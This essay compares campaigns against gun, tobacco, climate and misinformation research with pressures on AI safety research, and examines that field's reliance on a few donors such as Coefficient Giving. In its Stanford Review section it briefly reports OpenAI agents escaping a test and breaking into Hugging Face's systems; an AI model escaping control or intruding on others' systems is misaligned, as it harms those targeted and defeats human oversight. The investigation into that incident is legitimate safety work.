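A spending law signed in September 1996 provided that none of the money "made available for injury prevention and control" at the CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". The provision, named after Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, does not mention research and, read literally, bans only advocacy. But Congress also took $2.6 million from the agency's budget, exactly what the agency had spent on firearm injury research the year before, and gave it back only for work on traumatic brain injuries.

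The budget cut was clearer to officials than the wording of the restriction. Nobody had defined "promote", so a finding that guns in the home are dangerous might count as promoting gun control. Kellermann and his co-author Frederick Rivara wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2013 that no federal employee was willing to risk a career, or the agency's funding, to find out. In 2011 the *New York Times* reported that the CDC asked researchers it funded to tell it in advance about any paper involving firearms, and that it passed this information to the NRA as a courtesy. Congress extended the restriction to the rest of the health department, including the National Institutes of Health, in the 2012 budget.

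The amount of funding that gun violence research lost is disputed. Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a group campaigning for stricter gun laws, calculated in 2013 that the CDC's spending on firearm injury prevention had fallen by 96 per cent since 1996, to about $100,000 a year. That figure leaves out the Justice Department's research arm, which kept funding some studies of gun crime, and private foundations, which paid for others. The CDC's spending was small to begin with, and the sharp fall in gun homicides after 1993 might have lowered the subject's priority anyway.

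Comparing gun violence with other causes of death avoids the problem of choosing a starting year. David Stark and Nigam Shah estimated in *JAMA* in 2017 that federal research funding for gun violence between 2004 and 2015 came to about $22 million, or 1.6 per cent of what they would expect from the number of deaths. This comparison does not establish how much of the gap the amendment caused, because federal agencies spend unevenly for many reasons and had spent little on gun research before 1996 too. The 96 per cent figure fairly measures what happened inside the CDC but is a poor guide to the whole field.

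Dickey changed his mind, and in 2012 he and Rosenberg, his opponent in 1996, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the country needed the research and that scientists could do it without threatening gun owners' rights. President Obama told the CDC to resume such work in 2013, after the school shooting at Sandy Hook, but Congress did not provide the money he asked for. In 2018 lawmakers added a note to a spending bill accepting that the CDC had the authority to study the causes of gun violence. The budget for 2020 provided $25 million, split equally between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health. The Dickey Amendment was still in that budget, with nearly the same wording as 23 years earlier, but it no longer stopped the research once Congress had set money aside.

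### Tobacco companies and secondhand smoke

Cigarette makers spent decades contesting research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the heads of the largest American companies and the public relations executive John Hill set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954. Hill had persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, because paying for sceptical work would keep the link between smoking and disease in doubt.

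Research on secondhand smoke was a new threat to the tobacco industry because harm to bystanders is a strong reason to ban smoking indoors. A company can argue that smokers choose their own risk, but a waiter in a smoky restaurant hasn't chosen it. In December 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers.

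Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, decided to discredit the report. In a 2001 article in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz reconstructed its plan from company files. In 1993 a public relations firm working for Philip Morris created The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which presented itself as an independent group worried about poor research in public policy. The firm advised the coalition to also take up subjects such as global warming and nuclear waste so that tobacco would not stand out. Some of the people who later called for "sound science" no doubt meant it, and federal agencies do sometimes rely on weak studies, but this group was discredited because it concealed its purpose.

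The tobacco industry also recruited scientists abroad. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* describes a consultants' programme that ran from 1989 to 1999 and paid researchers through a Washington law firm. The companies encouraged them to seek government assignments, which would make them more credible. In the United States, the industry-funded Center for Indoor Air Research sponsored studies of causes of asthma other than smoke in poor city neighbourhoods. Damp homes and infections do cause breathing problems, so individual studies could be sound, but *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* concludes from the industry's own documents that the companies wanted the studies to play down the effect of smoke.

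Tobacco growers and manufacturers also sued the EPA in North Carolina, and there they had a respectable case. The American studies behind the agency's estimate showed a modest effect, with non-smokers married to smokers having about a 19 per cent higher risk of lung cancer. The agency reported this with a 90 per cent confidence interval instead of the usual 95, which makes a weak result look firmer. In 1998 Judge William Osteen threw out the main chapters on lung cancer, finding that the agency had committed itself to a conclusion before it began the research. Osteen was hard to dismiss as biased toward the industry, because a year earlier he had ruled that another federal agency could regulate tobacco.

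An appeals court cancelled the judge's ruling in 2002. The court held that the companies could not challenge the report in court because it was only advisory, and did not decide who was right about the statistics. In 2006 the US Surgeon General concluded that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30 per cent, close to the EPA's figure. The science went against the industry, but the judge's criticism of the procedure could still have been right.

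The companies also wanted the raw data behind studies that hurt them. In the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2005, Annamaria Baba and colleagues traced the industry's role in two laws on research data, including the Shelby Amendment of 1998, which opened all data from federally funded research to records requests. Scientists protested that a broad reading would damage their work, and the White House budget office narrowed the rule to the material needed to check a finding, excluding drafts, peer reviews and letters to colleagues. Russell and colleagues later recommended that Britain consider a similar distinction, which would have protected much of the East Anglia correspondence but still required the unit to release its list of stations.

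Glantz himself became a target in the mid-1990s, when he was a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, with a National Cancer Institute grant to study how the tobacco industry influenced state politics. In 1995 members of the House Appropriations Committee put language in a report telling the institute to stop funding it. According to a 2009 article by Anne Landman and Glantz in the *American Journal of Public Health*, the industry worked through third parties, which also ran advertisements against him and sued his university. Health organisations and the university defended him, and the institute kept funding the grant. Glantz has a stake in this account, as he does in the history of the "sound science" group, but both papers rest largely on company documents that anyone can read in an online archive at his university.

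The tobacco industry complained that Glantz was a campaigner who called himself a scientist. He was certainly a campaigner. James Enstrom, an epidemiologist at another University of California campus, describes him in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* as a long-time activist who wanted a society free of smokers. Enstrom had published a study, partly funded by the industry, that found no significant harm from secondhand smoke, and he says Glantz spent years attacking his honesty as well as his results. Enstrom's complaint deserves attention because a researcher with allies can also use personal attacks to suppress an unwelcome finding.

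In 1994, during the campaign against Glantz, an anonymous sender posted him several thousand pages of internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The company sued his university to get them back and lost, and the university put them online in 1995. Millions more pages became public after 1998, when the big manufacturers settled lawsuits brought by the attorneys general of 46 states. Smith and McDaniel (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, write that the papers showed that the industry had paid researchers and created its own organisations and journals to spread doubt about the dangers of smoking.

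The cigarette companies' leaked files did more damage than the East Anglia emails because they showed that the companies had known of dangers they publicly denied. The climate scientists' emails were often petty and sometimes improper, but the scientists privately believed in the warming they reported. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that the 1998 settlement dissolved three of the tobacco industry's research bodies, including the Center for Indoor Air Research. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public, and she barred them from re-creating those bodies in any form. The documents came out too late to prevent years of delay in restricting smoking.

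## What did the attacked fields have in common?

Misinformation research, climate science, gun violence research and tobacco research have little in common as sciences. They resemble each other more in who stood to lose from the findings, who paid for the work and how close the researchers were to government. Seven features of this kind recur in the four histories:

- Findings that imply regulation: if the research is right, governments or companies have grounds to restrict something people sell or want to do.
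- A wealthy industry opponent: an industry would lose money from the restriction and can pay for a long campaign against it.
- Few funders: one agency or a handful of donors pays for most of the work, so an opponent has to frighten only them.
- Ties to government: researchers advise officials, take public money or work for an agency.
- Researchers who also campaign: the people who publish the findings argue for the laws as well.
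- Predictions that opponents can mock: the field forecasts harms that most people cannot see yet, and some of the dates or numbers will be wrong.
- A fit with party identity: one party's voters already dislike the remedy or the people who propose it.

| Feature | Misinformation research | Climate science | Gun violence research | Tobacco research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings imply regulation | Partly: stricter platform rules more than laws | Yes: limits on coal and oil | Yes: gun control | Yes: smoking bans |
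| Wealthy industry opponent | No: politicians, legal groups and Elon Musk | Yes: fossil fuel companies | Partly: a rich lobby of gun owners | Yes: cigarette makers |
| Few funders | Partly: foundations and some federal grants | No: many governments | Yes, within public health: one federal agency | No: federal, state and charitable money |
| Ties to government | Yes: contacts with a federal security agency | Yes: UN reports for governments | Yes: a federal agency ran the programme | Yes: federal grants and an official risk report |
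| Researchers who campaign | Some | Some | Some | Yes, prominently |
| Predictions opponents can mock | Few: mostly studied posts already online | Yes: warming over decades | Few: studied past deaths | Few: studied existing disease |
| Fit with party identity | Strong after the 2020 election | Strong in the US by 2009 | Fairly strong by 1996 | Weak: both parties had tobacco-state defenders |
| Outcome | Stanford gave up most election work; agencies cancelled grants; a court dismissed the main lawsuit in 2026 | Inquiries upheld the science and criticised the secrecy; Virginia's demands failed | The main health agency nearly stopped funding it for over 20 years | The best-known researcher kept his grant; leaked files exposed the companies |

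The table's entries are judgements, and a specialist could reasonably change several of them. In the table, all four fields had ties to government, findings that implied some restriction, and at least some researchers who campaigned. That alone doesn't show that these features caused the attacks.

### Why the table could mislead

The table contains only fields that opponents attacked. Road safety engineers and food hygienists also produce findings that imply regulation, work closely with officials and sometimes campaign, but hardly anyone has organised against them. So a feature that all four attacked fields share may be just as common among fields that were not attacked.

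An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a country has 200 research fields that bear on public policy, and 10 of them have suffered a targeted backlash. All 10 have ties to government, and 8 have a wealthy industry opponent. Someone who studied only those 10 would conclude that government ties were more dangerous than a wealthy industry opponent.

Now suppose that 150 of the other 190 fields also have government ties, but only 12 have a wealthy opponent. A field with government ties then has a 10 in 160 chance of attack, about 6 per cent, which is barely above the 5 per cent average for all fields. A field with a wealthy opponent has an 8 in 20 chance, or 40 per cent, against about 1 per cent (2 in 180) for a field without one, though 12 of the 20 still escaped. Every attacked field in this invented country had government ties, so such ties might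 even be a precondition for attack, but knowing about them would hardly help anyone predict one.

The four real cases in the table are also not fully independent of one another. In *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, a podcast interview, the historian Naomi Oreskes says that four physicists who were very active in attacking climate science had also attacked the evidence on tobacco. The public relations firm behind the tobacco industry's "sound science" group had advised the group to take up global warming too. If some of the same people moved from tobacco to climate science, the features of climate science explain less of the attacks on it.

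### Fields that escaped or recovered

Ozone research had most of the seven features. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The remedy was to stop making a profitable product, and DuPont was the largest manufacturer. The industry brought a British scientist to the United States to tour the country and disparage the theory, and the president of one aerosol company blamed the KGB for the criticism of CFCs. Rowland campaigned openly for a ban. The forecasts were also easy to mock, since in 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that about 16 per cent of the ozone would eventually be lost, and in 1984 it predicted a loss of only 2 to 4 per cent.

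In 1985 British researchers reported that the ozone over Antarctica thinned drastically each spring, which no model had predicted. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs, in 1987, and the US Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988. Early that month DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. About three weeks later, after a large scientific review had blamed CFCs for ozone loss, DuPont, which could also expect to sell the substitutes, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

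Ozone research was not strongly tied to party identity in the 1980s, when a Republican administration negotiated the treaty, but it became so later. In September 1995, a few weeks before Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize for the science, House Republicans held a hearing that questioned it, and some members wanted to repeal the American ban. By then the big manufacturers had invested in substitutes, and the ban took effect on schedule. The visible ozone hole, the substitutes and the weak ties to party identity all helped to end the original fight, but we can't tell from one case which mattered most.

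Recombinant DNA research splices genes from one organism into another. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments in the field, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. Around 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health, the main funder, issued rules for its grantees in 1976. The biologists had warned of a hypothetical catastrophe, relied heavily on one funder and asked for restrictions, but nobody organised a campaign to discredit or defund them for it.

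The most likely reason is that the restrictions fell on the biologists themselves. Hardly any company had money at stake, since Genentech, the best-known early biotechnology firm, was founded in 1976. Most public criticism came from people who thought the scientists were too lax. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, led the city council to halt some experiments at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' panel examined them, and Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists were making public policy in private. When Congress considered binding laws in 1977, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. This case is weak evidence of what happens to researchers who want a law that restricts others, as many AI safety researchers do.

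*A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) offers a closer match, although it is about public controversy and not attacks on researchers. Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) are both sexually transmitted and can both cause cancer. American states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school with almost no opposition, and more than 90 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds had received it by the time states were considering the HPV vaccine. Dozens of states considered requiring the HPV vaccine too, and nearly all refused.

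Kahan and Landrum attribute much of the difference to decisions by the manufacturer, Merck. It sought fast-track approval, which meant offering the vaccine only to girls at first, and it paid for a campaign to get state legislatures to require it. The campaign worked through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing abortion restrictions. Merck also gave money to Rick Perry, the Texas governor, who ordered a mandate that the legislature overturned. Public health boards had approved earlier vaccines without much publicity, and religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose this one if the law didn't require it.

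The HPV and hepatitis B vaccines differ in more than their marketing. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to child, so parents had less reason to associate its vaccine with teenage sex. The Cultural Cognition Project's *HPV Vaccine* calls the controversy "foreseeable and foreseen", but Kahan's own research group runs that website, and the claim is easier to make in hindsight. Still, the comparison suggests that a subject's party identity isn't fixed and can depend on how the issue enters politics and who sponsors it.

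### Causes, forms and coincidences

Findings that imply regulation probably do cause attacks, since there is experimental as well as historical evidence for this. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, found that people doubt a problem more when they dislike the remedy. IFLScience reported that only 22 per cent of Republicans accepted climate scientists' warming forecast when it came with taxes or government regulation, but 55 per cent did when it came with free-market technology. The effect was not confined to conservatives, as Campbell and Kay also found it among supporters of gun control in a study about crime. The participants were ordinary people giving opinions, though, and organised opponents may attack a finding they privately believe, as cigarette companies did.

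The other likely cause is an opponent with a lot to lose and the means to organise. The fossil fuel industry is the clearest example. The historian Spencer Weart describes a campaign that spent millions of dollars, and eventually hundreds of millions, on everything from books to primary elections. He also describes personal attacks that led some climate scientists to ask for police protection. Ozone research recovered once its richest opponent no longer had much to lose. But the opponent need not be an industry, since politicians, activists and litigators led the attack on misinformation research.

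Scholars disagree about the role of party identity. Oreskes and Conway (2022) trace the rejection of science to older conservative hostility to government regulation. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Strange New Politics of Science* objects that Republicans trusted science more than Democrats did from the 1970s through the 1990s. Oreskes and Conway reply in effect that self-described conservatives, not all of whom are Republicans, had been losing trust since the late 1970s. The dispute matters less for explaining the tobacco industry's attacks, because a company can lobby a committee without public support.

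A related theory is that conservatives distrust "impact" science, which studies the harm that products do, more than "production" science, which helps to make them. The distinction fits AI, since safety research would count as impact science and model building as production science. A 2013 study of 798 people, described in the University of Florida's *Why Do Science Issues Seem to Divide us Along Party Lines*, found that conservatives trusted industrial chemists and petroleum geologists more than public health and environmental scientists. The sociologist Riley Dunlap welcomed the result but called the study preliminary and the effects modest.

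A much larger study has since weakened the theory. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens, 2025) surveyed 7,800 people and found that liberals generally trusted scientists more than conservatives did. *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the gap appeared in all 35 occupations, including industrial chemistry and petroleum geology, though it was widest in fields such as climatology and virology. The gap was not huge, with the most conservative participants giving scientists an average of 4.93 out of 7 and the most liberal 5.75. Gligorić blames politicians, think tanks and companies for the hostility more than he blames ordinary conservatives. The survey did not measure what elites do, so this is his interpretation, but it agrees with the four histories, in which a small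 number of organised people did most of the damage.

Party identity therefore seems to make an attack last longer and bring in the government, and it may be as much a result of the attack as a cause. The executive order against misinformation research and the 1995 revival of the ozone dispute both came after one party had adopted the complaint.

Three other features mostly determine what form an attack takes. Gun violence research had few funders, so a single clause in a spending bill could do it serious damage, while too many governments funded climate science for that to work. Ties to government made it possible to accuse misinformation researchers of censorship, and exposed the universities of East Anglia and Virginia to demands for documents. Researchers who campaign give their opponents quotations to use, as gun researchers did when they compared guns with cigarettes. None of these features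 seems enough to start an attack, because many fields that have not been attacked share them.

Predictions that opponents can mock are the weakest candidate for a common feature. Of the four attacked fields, only climate science made many of them. Ozone and recombinant DNA researchers also made alarming forecasts, some of them wrong, and did well. Failed forecasts make ridicule easier, but they may be little more than a coincidence in the climate case.

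### The comparison with climate change

Most published comparisons of AI safety with an earlier field choose climate change. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren points out that both debates involve a point of no return and people called doomers, and that both lack political will more than technical solutions. *Governing the unprecedented* criticises how rarely people draw such parallels, and *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends building organisations and relationships over many years.

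*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, comes closest to explaining why climate became a party issue. It argues that appeals to save the planet for everyone's children failed because the remedies threatened rich industries and matched what the left already wanted, and that activists made matters worse by taking up unrelated causes. It asks AI safety researchers not to comment publicly on other subjects, such as housing and immigration. The ozone case supports its point about industries, since opposition faded as the industry's interests changed. Its claim about unrelated causes rests mainly on anecdotes, and a commenter pointed out that even voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, were almost evenly split on climate action.

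*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a longtime climate advocate, warns against focusing on a single threshold. Many people came to regard 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The writer sees the same danger in arguments about the exact date when AI will match human abilities.

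These essays are mostly advice from people who want restrictions to succeed, and they start from the most famous fight. *Analysis of key AI analogies* sensibly warns against relying on any single comparison. Public opinion had also not followed the climate pattern by 2025. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a survey study led by Dror Walter, found that Americans thought less of AI scientists than of climate scientists but were less politically divided about them. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports that AI scientists scored 2.33 out of 5 in 2025 on whether their science causes unintended consequences, against 2.99 for climate scientists. But "AI scientists" includes the people who build the systems, so low trust in them could help the researchers who warn about those systems. The survey also came before the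 Trump administration's attacks in autumn 2026.

AI differs from all the earlier cases in its speed. Vykhrest (2025) notes in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and argues that AI leaves less time to learn from mistakes than social media did. Because AI progresses quickly, events can confirm or contradict a forecast within a few years, while climate scientists had to wait decades. The speed also makes late vindication less valuable. The lawsuit against the misinformation researchers lasted more than three years, and a comparable case against an AI safety group could end after the policy decision it was meant to influence.

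Some AI companies also warn of the dangers themselves, which cigarette makers never did in public while it could still have helped. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts the tobacco industry's calls for more research with AI executives' open talk of existential risk, which it treats as a business strategy. Whether or not that is fair, a company that has warned of catastrophe cannot easily claim later that the danger is imaginary. But the warnings also let critics accuse independent researchers of doing publicity for the industry. And the companies' agreement protects researchers less than DuPont's eventually did, because DuPont could switch to another product, whereas the AI companies are still racing to build the one they warn about.

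Climate scientists also had a broad consensus behind them by the time of the East Anglia emails, so their opponents had to dispute it or attack the scientists' honesty. AI safety research has no such consensus on its largest claim, that advanced systems could escape human control with catastrophic results, and some serious computer scientists reject it. Scientists can check the basic physics of greenhouse gases in a laboratory, but nobody can run a safe experiment on a system that does not exist yet. Politicians who want to defund the field can therefore quote real experts who doubt the claim, which makes it harder to tell critics who are honestly sceptical from those who have simply hired a sceptic. Researchers may also be too quick to treat honest sceptics as part of the attack.

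## Does dependence on a few donors make AI safety easy to attack?

AI safety research relies on one main funder, as gun violence research once did. That funder, Coefficient Giving, is private, so a spending bill can't cut off its money. But relying on one donor helps opponents, who can tell a single story about the whole field. If that donor has a scandal or changes its mind, dozens of groups suffer at once, and groups that share a donor look coordinated even when they aren't.

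### Who pays

The fullest public list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, updates regularly. Some of its figures are best guesses, and it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
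| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share of the total | 72 per cent | 54 per cent |

The 2025 share is fairly reliable. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's 2025 commitments to technical research, security and training at $351 million. With that narrower total, its share would be 69 per cent.

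The 2026 share is much less certain, because most of the other funders' figures are plans. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had published no list of them. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. If the foundation gave nothing and Longview only matched the $75 million it directed to all causes in 2025, Coefficient's share would be about 68 per cent. The total also counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another, and counts multi-year commitments in a single year. Coefficient probably supplied about 70 per cent of nonprofit funding in 2025 and will probably supply between half and two-thirds in 2026.

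Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported that donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provided more than $200 million of the over $1 billion Coefficient directed that year across all causes. But Moskovitz also gives through other channels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend projects to a donor, and until recently that donor was usually Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) names him as the only funder of a $34.92 million round. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him, providing $29 million of the $63 million in the main round. Both are also backing Lightcone Commons, a new fund that works similarly.

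The Future of Life Institute is a much smaller grantmaker, with eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025. It is better known for its campaigns, such as the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Much of its money comes from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

Governments pay for little of the work outside their own institutes. UK AISI runs a fund of just over £27 million for alignment research, but companies and foundations contribute to it. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation have started a joint programme for universities, with awards of about $1.5 million each.

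### What happened when FTX failed

The field has already lost one large donor in a matter of days. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous donor in effective altruism. In February 2022 his foundation opened the Future Fund to pay for work on threats to humanity's long-term future, including AI, and by September the fund had committed about $160 million. In early November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

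Some grantees had planned around money that never came, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Others had received their grants and had to give them back. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a failed company recover certain payments from the two years before its collapse, if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. Donors get nothing of similar value for a charitable gift, so an honest charity could owe the money even after spending it.

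Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in 2023 to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX's charitable arm in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as an evaluation team, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. FTX's lawyers asked the bankruptcy court for records about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety. Prosecutors charged none of these groups, but their managers had to deal with lawyers for months, and their names appeared in news stories about the FTX fraud.

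The damage also reached people who had never taken FTX money. AFP reports that effective altruism grew steadily until 2022 and then went through several difficult years. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) paused most new commitments in the area while it worked out what it could afford, and invited applications from groups that had lost FTX grants. This helped keep the field going but also made it more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

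Nobody could fill the gap if Coefficient withdrew. If it had given half as much in 2025, the other funders on Manifund's list would have had to more than double their giving to make up the difference. Funders also withdraw without a scandal. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, decided to leave a handful of causes that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the unwelcome surprise. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a grant recommendation over the recipient's public statements, which it described as objectionable and contrary to its values. Donors are entitled to do this, but a researcher with only two or three possible funders has good reason to be careful about what those funders hear.

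### One donor, one story

The story about the donors predates the Trump administration's campaign by three years. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, run similar programmes.

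Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy welcomed candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks but also said the programme valued ideological diversity. He also found that a RAND researcher had sent a proposal for licensing AI developers to about 40 congressional staff and asked others to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the draft wasn't final. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring for research on AI and biosecurity.

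These were fair questions, and Bordelon's article gave the groups room to answer. The retellings were less careful. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Bordelon had taken many of the fellows' names and placements from Horizon's own website. A week after his article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new policy groups, most linked to effective altruism and some to Moskovitz's money.

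Two years later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, used the same donors to support a bigger claim. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI catastrophe and traced over $1 billion to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

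The $1 billion figure is plausible, and Coefficient alone now expects to commit that much in a year, but Sacks's conclusion does not follow. His evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, whereas the donors worry about extinction. If the donors had bought public opinion, people ought to share their fears.

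The main critics in Bordelon's reporting were academics who wanted Congress to regulate AI's existing harms first, while Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible. Both could still attack the field by naming the same few donors. A field with fifty medium-sized donors would be harder to describe in a sentence, and a critic would have to explain why all fifty wanted the same thing.

### The Stanford Review's network

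The longest chain of links appeared in an October 2026 article in The Stanford Review. It treats an open letter from AI company staff, an independent investigation and a researcher's resignation as parts of one campaign. All three came after OpenAI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The Review was right that Coefficient Giving and Redwood Research are linked, and the link is closer than it reported. METR and Redwood published their investigation of the incident on 26 August. Two weeks later, Coefficient announced that its staff had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, and it mentioned the investigation when praising the group. Anyone can check on Coefficient's website whether the investigators depended on a donor that favours stricter rules.

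The claims about Tallinn are less reliable. The Review names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute as backers of Encode AI, a nonprofit that helped to organise the letter, and says Tallinn founded and now leads both. According to Manifund, Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund but does not run it. The company that organises its grants has its own chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, and a two-person board that does not include Tallinn. He still decides where his own money goes, so the error does not greatly overstate his influence. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) also listed Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute as separate funders of one grant round, so it is wrong to treat them as one source of money. The Review missed that Moskovitz now pays for nearly half of the fund's main round, which is a better link.

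The article names no donor for METR. It cites the founder's account on the Effective Altruism Forum, a student society she started in 2015 and METR's origins inside the Alignment Research Center. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. That policy would not rule out a grant from Coefficient, but it makes METR a poor example of an evaluator funded by an AI company.

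Several of the other links add very little. The Review connects a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, another organiser of the letter, to Bankman-Fried through Longview, which it says received $17.9 million from the Future Fund. But the Review dates his time at Longview to 2024 and 2025, after FTX had collapsed and Bankman-Fried had gone to jail. The article also reports whom one of Redwood's founders used to date. An account on the Effective Altruism Forum is weak evidence of a link, because anyone can open one and some people who post there are critics.

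The best evidence of planning concerns Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online, and Encode's general counsel shared the announcement within 15 minutes. Coxon must have arranged the interview in advance, and some of his allies may have known it was coming. People who resign in protest often plan this way, and nothing in the article connects the timing to a donor.

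Shared funding is weak evidence of a plan because, in a field where funding is as concentrated as it is in AI safety, an investigator will nearly always find a common funder, even among groups that have never spoken to one another. Suppose seven in ten groups take money from the same donor. If an investigator picks five groups at random, the chance that at least two of them share that donor is about 97 per cent. The seven in ten is a made-up figure, since a donor's share of the money is not its share of the groups.

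Investigators who share a funder may still share an outlook, because the funder chooses whom to support. That is a good reason to want investigators with other funders too. But the Review does not dispute any finding in the 91-page report, and it concedes that the recommendations might well reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Does the money set the agenda?

The better criticism of the donors is that by paying for the experts, they can decide which problem lawmakers hear about first, without telling anyone what to write. Congress focuses on any one subject only briefly, and it has few staff who understand AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's principles for AI, told Bordelon that Congress might get only "one shot" at the technology. By then Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security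 and Emerging Technology, nearly all of that think tank's funding, and had paid for related work at several others.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that the agenda would also help the biggest companies, because only a few could comply with a licensing system. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of them. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the organisation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. A spokesman replied that the rules would burden only developers of the most powerful systems, not start-ups. Who is right depends on where a law sets the threshold and whether it stays there as smaller companies build stronger models.

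Donors can remedy some of the conflict of interest by giving away what they gain from AI companies. Moskovitz pledged in 2023 to put any return from Anthropic into his philanthropy. In October 2026, according to Manifund, Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures would by default give their stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that their policy grants don't depend on how well those companies do.

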